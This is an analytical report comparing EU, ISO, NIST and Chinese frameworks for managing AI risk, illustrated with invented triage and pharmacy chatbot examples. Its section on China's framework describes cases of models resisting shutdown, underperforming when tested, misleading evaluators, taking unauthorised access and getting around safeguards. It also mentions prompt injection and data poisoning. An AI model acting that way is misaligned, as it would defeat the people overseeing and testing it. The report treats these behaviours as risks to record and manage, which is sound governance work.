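Discrimination fits fairly well, because it often appears as a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients speak through an interpreter, and 50 of them are urgent. The tool misses 8 of these 50 (16%), but only 12 of the other 450 urgent patients (less than 3%). If the re-check catches 80% of misses in both groups, total injuries fall below the company's limit, yet urgent patients with an interpreter remain six times as likely to go without timely care. Language is one of the protected characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The company could add a criterion for the largest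 acceptable gap between groups, though a court may not accept that gap.

The draft defines severity as a measure of a hazard's possible consequences. This definition is harder to apply to privacy, because under the draft an interference with privacy requires no detriment. For example, a hospital employee who opens a patient's triage record without permission interferes with the patient's privacy, even if the patient never finds out and nothing else happens.

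How often a harm occurs is also the wrong test for many rights. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. Freedom from torture and degrading treatment is the usual example of an absolute right. No provider may decide that one case of degrading treatment in 20,000 is acceptable, even though engineers accept some residual risk because they cannot reduce it to zero. The Charter requires any limitation of a qualified right, such as privacy, to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate, so an intrusion that fails these tests is unlawful even if it is rare.

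The draft's definition of acceptable risk adds another difficulty. It refers to "the current values of society", but fundamental rights exist partly to protect people from what a majority would accept.

The drafters anticipated several of these objections. Annex C covers how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interferences. Under the definitions, everyone under 18 is vulnerable, as are people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, and vulnerability can be temporary, for instance after a job loss. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) also notes the explicit attention to vulnerable people. Providers can consult those affected or their "proxies", such as advocacy groups. How affected people perceive an interference may inform the assessment but does not decide it.

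The Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has published an open-ended list of risk factors related to a system's sector, its users and the groups it affects. The list can help providers find problems that a search for technical faults would miss, but they cannot use it to determine when they have reduced a risk far enough. The product safety method was designed for that purpose.

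The method can therefore handle fundamental rights if the provider adds a legal step before the estimate. The triage company should first check whether the law permits an interference at all, such as recording patients' conversations. It should estimate how often things will go wrong and compare the result with a limit only if the law permits the interference.

Some critics object more to who writes the standards than to the method. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see whom the experts work for. It argued that the public has an overriding interest in knowing this because the standards have legal effect and affect fundamental rights.

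The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity and that it may not interfere with technical content. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not draft. The Commission's digital department had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission said it has control at the end of the process, when it reviews each standard before citing it. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

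That review can catch a standard that falls short of the Act. It is less suited to showing whose interests shaped a choice that the Act leaves open, such as the level of acceptable risk. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026).

### ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

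Many companies already manage AI risks under international standards, which focus on the organisation using them. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of whoever applies the standard. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this approach to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work.

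A company that follows ISO 31000 might record the missed heart attack because it could lead to a lawsuit or a lost contract, while under prEN 18228 the company records it because a patient may suffer. The two approaches often produce the same entry, but they differ when a harm costs the company nothing, for example when patients who need an interpreter never learn that the tool serves them worse. The JRC calls the differences between the two kinds of risk management fundamental, and prEN 18228 expressly excludes risks faced by organisations.

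The contrast is easy to overstate, though. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and societies. Both AI standards suggest the same 11 objectives: accountability, AI expertise, the availability and quality of training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. They also list seven sources of risk, which a provider can use as prompts when looking for hazards under the European draft:

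| Risk source | Possible example in the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Patients arrive with combinations of illnesses that the tests did not cover |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | The nurse cannot see why the tool marked a patient "can wait" |
| Level of automation | The tool hands difficult cases back to a nurse who has no time for them |
| Machine learning | The training data contain too few unusual heart attacks |
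| System hardware | A faulty monitor supplies the wrong blood pressure |
| System life cycle | The company releases an update without repeating its tests |
| Technology readiness | The technique has worked in research but not in a busy hospital |

These sources can conflict with the objectives. Thoropass, a compliance company, warns in its list of AI risks that too much transparency can endanger privacy, security and intellectual property.

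Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, names both prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 23894 as technical references in its non-binding guide to risk management. Using them together is reasonable, but ISO/IEC 23894 cannot provide a presumption of conformity because it contains only guidance, not requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but certification to it does not show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission explains in its question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore requested a separate European standard.

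### The state of the European standards

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, says it was adopted on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert, it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

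The October 2025 draft of CEN's standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It covers design, data, suppliers, changes to the system and incident reports, and includes an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system can build the new requirements into its existing procedures, and another annex shows how the two standards correspond. The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts contributed to the drafting, welcomed the standard in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

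However, the presumption that EN 18286 brings covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, as the commentator adamleonsmith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. It does not cover the risk management, accuracy or human oversight of the triage company's tool.

The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, but only quality management has a finished standard. The risk management draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. In Germany the public could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

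EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, the risk management standard could provide a presumption of conformity by the summer of 2027, a few months before the high-risk duties for triage tools and other listed uses begin in December. That leaves little room for delay, and the draft already went out for comment almost 15 months after its due date of February 2025.

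The risk management standard also makes parts of another unfinished document, prEN 18229-1, compulsory. It describes that draft as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but CEN's catalogue entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, now lists only logging. Some other references between the drafts are also out of date. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers readers to Annex F of prEN 18228 for fundamental rights, but the May 2026 version of prEN 18228 covers them in Annex C and has no Annex F. A provider that bases its procedures on these drafts should record the date of each version it used and cite requirements by subject as well as clause number.

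## Using the NIST framework's risk categories

Most of the European standards are still drafts, but developers have been able to use the US framework since January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is free, voluntary and written for every sector. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce it. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile, which lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions.

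### Harms, characteristics and functions

The framework groups harms into those to people, organisations and ecosystems. "People" covers individuals, communities and society. "Ecosystems" covers the natural environment and interconnected systems such as supply chains and global finance. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about warfarin, and the customer bleeds and sues, the bleeding is a harm to a person and the lawsuit is a harm to an organisation. NIST counts both, whereas the European draft prEN 18228 leaves out the lawsuit. A company can therefore keep both in one NIST record, but it should put them in separate columns, or it may use its own costs as a measure of the harm to the customer.

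NIST also describes what a trustworthy system is like, under seven headings:

- **Valid and reliable**: it does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so.
- **Safe**: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient**: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
- **Accountable and transparent**: people who deal with it can get information about the system and its outputs.
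- **Explainable and interpretable**: they can find out how it produced an output and what the output means.
- **Privacy-enhanced**: it protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting what others can observe.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed**: its developers have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination.

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, which often conflict. If the pharmacy stores every conversation, it can trace bad answers more easily, but it also creates a record of its customers' illnesses. NIST advises organisations to settle such conflicts openly and to be able to justify the result, but it offers no formula for settling them.

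The practical part of the framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under Map, it describes the system's purpose, users, limits and third-party components, and should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or release the system. Measure covers testing and tracking. Under Manage, the organisation decides which risks to treat first, what to monitor after release and when to switch a system off.

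Each function has categories and numbered subcategories, such as Govern 1.3. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then Map, but they may change the order, pick only some subcategories and return to earlier ones. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. A company that says it "follows the NIST framework" therefore reveals little about what it did unless it lists the subcategories it applied.

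### The 12 risks of generative AI

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST's profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines 12 risks that this technology creates or makes worse. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group them, which corresponds closely to system failure, misuse and societal harm. The third column below follows that footnote. The fourth adds a second heading where NIST's description of the risk supports one.

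| Risk | What it covers | NIST's heading | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse | |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated, that may mislead users | System failure | |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hateful or stereotyping material, and advice to self-harm or break the law | System failure | Misuse |
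| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data | All three | |
| Environmental impacts | Effects on ecosystems of the computing that models need | Societal harm | |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Amplified bias, worse results for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output | System failure | Societal harm |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying too much on a system, avoiding it needlessly, treating it as human or becoming attached to it | Misuse | Societal harm |
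| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of misleading content, including disinformation campaigns | Misuse | System failure |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks with the help of AI, and new ways to attack AI systems | Misuse | System failure |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, exposed trade secrets and plagiarism | Societal harm | System failure |
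| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and similar imagery | Misuse | |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models or software that nobody can trace or has properly vetted | System failure | |

Six of the risks fit two headings, and data privacy fits all three. For example, a propagandist can harm information integrity by misusing a model to flood a social network with fake news reports, but a model can also harm it unintentionally by confabulating. The first problem needs limits on what users may do, and the second needs a more accurate model, so a developer who files the risk under only one heading may prepare for only one of these problems.

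Bias becomes a societal harm when many organisations rely on the same model. If one lender's model wrongly rejects a borrower, she can try another lender, unless they all use that model. NIST calls this shared reliance an "algorithmic monoculture".

NIST's least convincing classification is human-AI configuration, which it puts under misuse. A doctor who trusts a fluent but false summary of a patient's file is using the product as its maker intended, so calling this misuse wrongly blames the doctor. When millions of people become attached to companion apps, "societal harm" describes the problem better, and Bengio and colleagues also class it as systemic.

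NIST's list includes only risks supported by empirical evidence in 2024 and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It therefore omits loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a malfunction. It also omits job loss, although NIST mentions effects on labour markets in its introduction. The text on weapons is dated because it relies on studies of models from 2024 or earlier, which found that language models gave little help beyond what a search engine offers.

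NIST labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses. About 70 actions are labelled "information integrity", 18 "confabulation" and only four "environmental". These counts are a poor guide to how serious the risks are. The public working group that advised NIST dealt with just four topics: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). Information integrity has so many actions because provenance falls mostly under it.

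### Confabulation, from category to record

The chatbot's answer about warfarin and ibuprofen is a confabulation. NIST attributes such errors to how generative models work. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data. This often produces a correct statement, but sometimes produces a false one in the same confident tone.

A pharmacy could combine the following actions to manage this risk. The codes are NIST's, and GV, MP, MS and MG stand for the framework's four functions.

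| Suggested action | What the pharmacy does |
|---|---|
| Set minimum performance thresholds for approving release (GV-1.3-002) | Decides to accept at most one serious injury in ten years |
| Compare outputs with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001) | Has pharmacists write model answers to 1,500 drug questions |
| Check that a metric captures what it is meant to measure (MS-2.13-001) | Words the questions as customers do, with brand names and spelling mistakes |
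| Avoid conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001) | Gives no weight to the model's pass in a pharmacy licensing exam |
| Evaluate the system in real-world conditions (MS-4.2-002) | Runs a trial in a few shops, with a pharmacist checking every answer |
| Monitor for confabulation after release (MG-4.1-002) | Has a pharmacist review a random sample of answers each month |
| Retrain or retire models that exceed defined limits (MG-3.2-009) | Sends all drug questions to a person until the supplier has fixed the model |
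| Track errors, near misses and harm (MG-4.3-002) | Logs dangerous answers even when no customer acted on them |

The second action, comparing answers with the truth, is the most obvious test for confabulation, but NIST labels it only "information integrity". No action under Map carries the confabulation label. A developer who filters the profile for confabulation will therefore miss this test, and should also read the neighbouring categories.

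The pharmacy then has to turn its limit into an error rate it can test. In the invented example from the start, the chatbot takes 10,000 drug questions a year, and one in 200 dangerous answers leads to a serious injury. A limit of one serious injury in ten years therefore allows 20 dangerous answers a year, or 0.2% of all answers. The original chatbot's error rate of 1% was five times this limit.

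If a test of *n* questions produces no dangerous answers, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.2%, it needs 1,500 questions with no dangerous answers, or about 2,400 with one. Three dangerous answers in 1,500 would not be enough, because the measured rate would be 0.2% but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%.

The profile contains none of these numbers. The pharmacy chose the limit, the sample size and the confidence level itself. It also assumed that one in ten customers acts on a dangerous answer. If two in ten do, the same model injures twice as many people. NIST warns that excessive trust in automated systems can make confabulation more harmful, so the pharmacy should study how customers behave as well as what the model writes.

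Monitoring after release raises a similar sample-size problem. Suppose the pharmacist reviews 125 answers a month and an update pushes the rate of dangerous answers back up to 1%. Two months of reviews would have about a 92% chance of including at least one dangerous answer, but that chance would be 39% even at the acceptable rate of 0.2%. One dangerous answer should therefore prompt a larger sample before anyone concludes that the model has got worse.

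The pharmacy should record all this. An entry for confabulation would give the limit, who set it and when, the test questions, the model's version, the number of dangerous answers, the measures taken and the person responsible. For incidents, NIST suggests recording at least an identifier for the system, a title, the reporter, the source, the data reported, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. The pharmacy should add the model's version to these as well, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the warfarin answer came from the model that passed the test or from a later update.

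### What is current in December 2026

NIST wrote the profile to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, and NIST still offers it on its page *AI Risk Management Framework* for use alongside the framework. The profile was never binding on private developers, so the revocation did not relieve them of any duty to follow it. The framework itself has a firmer basis because Congress required it by statute.

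NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 remains available. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This clearly affects at least one heading, Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce.

The instruction concerns the framework, but changes to it could also affect the profile. Five of the profile's actions come under Govern 3, including independent evaluations and rules on which questions a chatbot should refuse. If NIST deletes or renumbers that category, their codes will no longer match the framework. The profile's entry on information integrity could also be affected, because it discusses misinformation at length. As with the European drafts, a developer should therefore record the versions it used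 and not rely on codes alone. A chatbot that serves Turkish speakers badly would still harm them even if the framework no longer used the term for that risk.

NIST has also started several new documents. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It has also released a preliminary draft of a separate Cyber AI Profile, which it planned to discuss at a workshop in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that this profile adds priorities for AI to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

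NIST is also working on how to test models. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers have never seen the data, they cannot train a model on the answers. Such grades could help the pharmacy choose a model, but they would not replace its own 1,500 questions. In November, NIST requested comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, NIST, 2026). The profile's dated passage on weapons is about uplift.

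"SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has recently used where it would earlier have written "AI". The term also appears in a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that NIST (2026) opened for comment until 18 December. Developers who search NIST's publications only for "AI" may miss these documents.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft most directly relevant to record-keeping, covers technology risk in general. It describes a method for combining cybersecurity, privacy, supply chain and "super intelligence" risks so that executives can compare them in financial, mission and reputational terms. This helps a board divide its budget, but it is a poor way to rank harms that cost the company nothing. The pharmacy should therefore report expected injuries to its board as well as expected costs.

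### How voluntary guidance gains legal effect

A company does not have to adopt the framework, use the 12 categories, carry out any suggested action or report its results to NIST. NIST does not issue certificates of compliance. The framework can have legal effect only if someone other than NIST decides to refer to it.

Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence only if it followed the Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. This condition doesn't apply if the company learned of the violation from other people's feedback or its own testing. The Act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change the condition without a vote in Texas, and a company that relies on the profile has to follow NIST's revisions.

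The defence would matter little to the pharmacy, because Texas's prohibitions on private companies mostly concern intentional conduct, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. An accidental wrong answer about warfarin would rarely violate them.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the other well-known example. It would have required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate through a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)). The act never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

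Colorado's new law no longer requires risk management programmes tied to NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, according to the legal news site LawFuel. It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, which only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). These duties apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

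*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that legislators removed important safety requirements, including the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Following the NIST framework no longer gives developers a specific legal benefit in Colorado, and compliance guides from before May 2026 that promise one are out of date. Records kept under the framework can still help developers meet the new duties, since they already describe the system's purpose, data and limits. California takes a looser approach in its law on frontier models, which requires large developers to publish how they take recognised standards into account.

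Contracts probably reach more companies than these statutes do. In the profile, NIST suggests that organisations buying AI write quality and security standards into their contracts, reserve the right to evaluate the supplier's processes and assign liability for incidents. A public agency can also make following the framework a condition of a tender. A promise to "comply with the NIST framework" has no clear meaning because the framework has no pass mark, so small suppliers are safer promising particular actions and test results.

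The framework can also matter in court. Crowell & Moring expects that the Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company took enough care over cybersecurity. The same reasoning could apply to the Generative AI Profile. A lawyer for the warfarin patient might argue that a careful pharmacy would have tested for confabulation because a public agency had recommended it. A court would not have to accept that argument, and a pharmacy with good records could answer it, unless the records show that it found a confabulation rate of 0.5%, above its own limit of 0.2%, and released the chatbot anyway.

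### The missing thresholds

Like the European draft on risk management, the framework deliberately lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk. NIST's *Framing Risk*, the web version of the framework's first chapter, argues that the acceptable level depends heavily on the context and use, changes over time, and varies with an organisation's priorities and resources. NIST says users should follow any limits that laws, professional rules or sector guidelines already set, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where none exist. It concedes that in some contexts a risk management framework may not be ready for use until people resolve what is tolerable.

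The argument is a good reason not to set a single numerical limit for all AI, and the same holds for the European draft. It is a weaker reason to set no numerical limits at all, because NIST could include worked examples for particular uses in its profiles and keep them voluntary. The generative AI profile recommends minimum thresholds but gives no example of one.

A bigger problem is that NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". Here the pharmacy's customers bear the risk of bleeding, while the pharmacy gets the savings from a cheaper service. A company in that position has a reason to set its limit for acceptable risk too high, even if it acts in good faith. NIST's recommendation to consult affected communities helps, but the company still sets the limit.

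The framework does set one limit on acceptable risk. When serious harm is imminent or already happening, or when catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risk. This advice is clear enough for an obvious emergency, but it gives little guidance on a chatbot that injures one customer every two years, a pattern people may not notice unless they look for it.

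A human baseline would be a better starting point for such cases, as it would for the triage tool. The pharmacy could give the same 1,500 questions to its own staff and require the chatbot to do at least as well. NIST recognises that such comparisons are needed but difficult, because people and AI systems perform tasks differently. A pharmacist who is unsure may ask which other medicines the customer takes, whereas a chatbot may answer at once. The pharmacy should therefore count a sensible follow-up question as a safe answer.

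There is also no good evidence yet of how much the framework improves safety. In 2023 NIST left evaluating its effectiveness for later and encouraged users to check whether their own risk management had improved. Until there is better evidence, the framework is most useful for finding risks and organising the work on them. Bodies that know a particular use well will have to set the limits on acceptable risk. For instance, a pharmacy regulator could set a maximum rate of dangerous answers for drug-advice chatbots. NIST already tells users to follow sector rules of that kind where they exist.

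## Using China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese standards committee TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. It is the closest Chinese equivalent to NIST's main framework, which has not changed since 2023. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, guided the work, and specialist agencies, research institutes and companies helped draft it.

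TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with principles and a classification of risks. It then sets out technical countermeasures, governance measures, and guidelines for people who build, run or use AI. Three appendices cover grading, AI agents and trustworthy AI. An official English translation follows the Chinese text in the same document. The translation's table of contents uses "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another for the same class of risks, so quotations from it are worth checking against the Chinese.

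### Three classes of risk

TC260 looks at AI in three ways and derives a class of risk from each. As a technology, AI has flaws and weaknesses, which create inherent risks. As a tool, it creates application risks, because people can use it wrongly or maliciously. As an imitation and extension of human intelligence, it creates derivative risks, which include its effects on society, culture, ethics and the natural environment, and the possibility that it escapes human control.

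The inherent class has 17 entries in four groups. The examples here are invented.

| Group | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Hallucination | A chatbot makes up a drug dosage |
| Models | Unreliable safety mechanisms | A user strips the safeguards from a downloaded model |
| Models | Injection attacks | Hidden text on a web page makes a chatbot ignore its rules |
| Models | Behaviour that departs from expectations | A model gives itself access rights that nobody granted |
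| Algorithms | Poor explainability | Nobody can work out why a system rejected a loan |
| Algorithms | Bias and discrimination | A hiring tool marks down applicants from rural schools |
| Algorithms | Weak robustness | A camera system fails in fog |
| Data | Unsuitable training content | A model learns from false news reports |
| Data | Unclear sources | A developer has no record of where its texts came from |
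| Data | Poor labelling | Untrained staff label X-rays wrongly |
| Data | Poisoning | An attacker plants false entries in a knowledge base |
| Data | Improper data processing | A model reveals a phone number from its training data |
| Data | False personal information | A chatbot accuses an innocent man of a crime |
| Data | Flawed synthetic data | A model that learned from AI output handles rare cases badly |
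| Computing | Insecure infrastructure | An intruder steals a model's weights |
| Computing | Insecure components | A plug-in contains a backdoor |
| Computing | Supply chain disruption | Export controls cut off a developer's chips |

The entry on safety mechanisms lists weaknesses in both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the maker cannot repair every copy. A developer using either type of model therefore has risks to record under this entry.

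The supply chain entry is more political, because TC260 uses it to blame "individual countries" for blocking supplies through technology monopolies and export controls. A chip shortage mainly threatens the developer and harms users only if the service fails. NIST's framework would count this kind of risk to the organisation, but the European draft would not.

The entry on behaviour that departs from expectations goes furthest beyond ordinary software faults. It covers models that break rules to complete a task, take access or resources without permission, get around safeguards, mislead evaluators or refuse instructions. TC260 adds a box of cases from industry reports, including models that interfered with their own shutdown and models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised that they were being tested. TC260 concludes that such behaviour also casts doubt on safety evaluations.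 A developer who records a good test result under this entry should therefore include any evidence that the model recognised the test.

The application class begins with AI agents, which have four entries on permissions, planning, tools and memory. Robots, or "embodied" AI, and cybersecurity follow.

| Group | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Faulty perception | Glare hides a pedestrian from a delivery robot |
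| Robots | Unsafe physical action | A factory robot strikes a worker it took for a crate |
| Robots | Harmful interaction with people | A lonely patient becomes dependent on a care robot |
| Robots | Failures in groups | One faulty robot brings a whole warehouse to a halt |
| Cybersecurity | Spread of attack skills | An amateur orders a complex attack in plain language |
| Cybersecurity | Lagging defences | A filter for known attacks misses one that keeps changing |
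| Cybersecurity | Autonomous attacks | An agent breaks into a server to finish a legitimate task |

The class includes more than these groups. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already listed false content, deepfakes that fool face recognition, employees pasting business secrets into chatbots, and criminals using AI to learn how to commit crimes as application risks. It also covered help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, "information cocoons" (personalised services that keep people within their existing preferences) and "cognitive warfare", such as fake news that interferes in another country's affairs. A developer who has classified risks under these older headings should check the current wording in section 2.2 of version 3.0.

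Version 2.0 is a useful guide to the individual entries in the derivative class. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a project that posts a European standards expert to China, lists job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, the amplification of bias, and threats to education and innovation. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) adds emotional dependence on humanlike AI and ethical problems in biology and genetics, where AI makes biological information easier to obtain. These descriptions are a year older than the current version, 3.0, so developers should check them against its section 2.3.

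### Misuse, system failure and societal harm

The three Chinese classes look as if they should match system failure, misuse and societal harm in that order, but the match is poor.

| | Inherent | Application | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker poisons training data | An amateur launches a cyberattack | |
| System failure | A chatbot makes up a dosage | A robot injures a worker | AI escapes human control |
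| Societal harm | | Some countries' cyber defences fall behind others' | Demand for labour falls |

System failure appears in all three columns. The inherent class also includes attacks, because TC260 classifies them by the weakness in the technology that made them possible. A developer who looks for malicious use only among the application risks will miss poisoning and injection attacks.

The same fault can also belong in two classes. TC260 classifies hallucination as an inherent risk but lists it again among the causes of unsafe physical action by robots. Many inherent entries correspond to what the European draft calls a hazard, and many application entries describe the situation or harm that follows. The pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer about warfarin is a hallucination, and the resulting bleeding fits version 1.0's application entry on AI errors in diagnosis and treatment that endanger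 people's safety.

The pharmacy should therefore record both entries and link them. Counting them separately would make one chain of events look like two risks, and recording only the hallucination would leave out who could get hurt.

The framework is more precise about misuse than many Western documents. The Chinese text uses three words, which the official English version of 1.0 translates as "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". A customer who asks an order-tracking chatbot about warfarin is an example of misuse, while a fraudster who makes it write fake prescriptions is an example of malicious use. Translators of Chinese risk files should keep the three terms distinct.

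### Where loss of control appears

In version 1.0, loss of control was the last of 26 entries. TC260 put it among the ethical risks of applying AI and described a distant scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize power from humans.

Loss of control falls under all three risk classes in version 3.0 of the framework. AI escaping human control is a derivative risk, a model resisting shutdown is an inherent risk, and an agent attacking a computer system on its own initiative is an application risk. TC260 also lists preventing loss of control among its five governance principles, and says in the preface that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or manage. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, classify loss of control only as a malfunction.

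Splitting the risk across entries makes sense because a developer can test today whether a model obeys a shutdown command, but not whether AI will one day escape human control altogether. However, an engineer may record a failed shutdown test as a model fault without telling whoever assesses the derivative risks, so the two entries should refer to each other.

The phrase "loss of control" also causes confusion because the framework uses it for different risks. Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which Sheehan and Singer explain as the danger that terrorists and extremists obtain that knowledge through AI. This is malicious use, which can happen without the AI disobeying anyone. In the entry on groups of robots, the same Chinese word (失控) describes a single machine that goes wrong. A search for the phrase will therefore turn up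 a weapons risk, a faulty robot and an AI system beyond human control, and each needs different safeguards.

### What changed between versions

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Inherent and application | Derivative added | The same three |
| Grading | Proposed, without levels | Three factors and five levels | The same three factors, with principles in Appendix 1 |
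| Guidelines follow | Roles | Stages of the life cycle | Stages of the life cycle |
| Notable additions | | Detail on open models, jobs and weapons | Separate entries for agents and robots |

Secondary sources can be wrong about the framework's history. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but the text of that version has only two. Version 1.0 did mention some risks that now belong in the derivative class, such as changing views on employment, but listed them among the ethical risks of applying AI. A company with records from 2024 may therefore need to move such entries to the derivative class.

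Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 referred to jobs only briefly and ambiguously before version 2.0, in which it predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. They also describe version 2.0 as China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open models. Developers who build on a flawed open model can spread its defects to many products, and criminals can retrain one for their own purposes. TC260 proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, a countermeasure Sheehan and Singer found "unsatisfying".

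The change to the guidelines matters more for daily work. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a move from a static list of risks to a method for the whole life cycle.

Version 3.0 addresses AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In interview excerpts published in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that agents and robots need their own entries because agents' actions now have tangible effects in the physical world. The case of a robot hitting someone because its model misread a camera image supports his argument, since a developer who recorded only the model's error would leave out the injury.

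### Grading a system

Version 1.0 sorted risks by type but, unlike the EU AI Act, did not assign them risk levels, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out. It did call for a grading system, and it proposed registering AI systems that exceed a certain computing capacity or serve particular industries.

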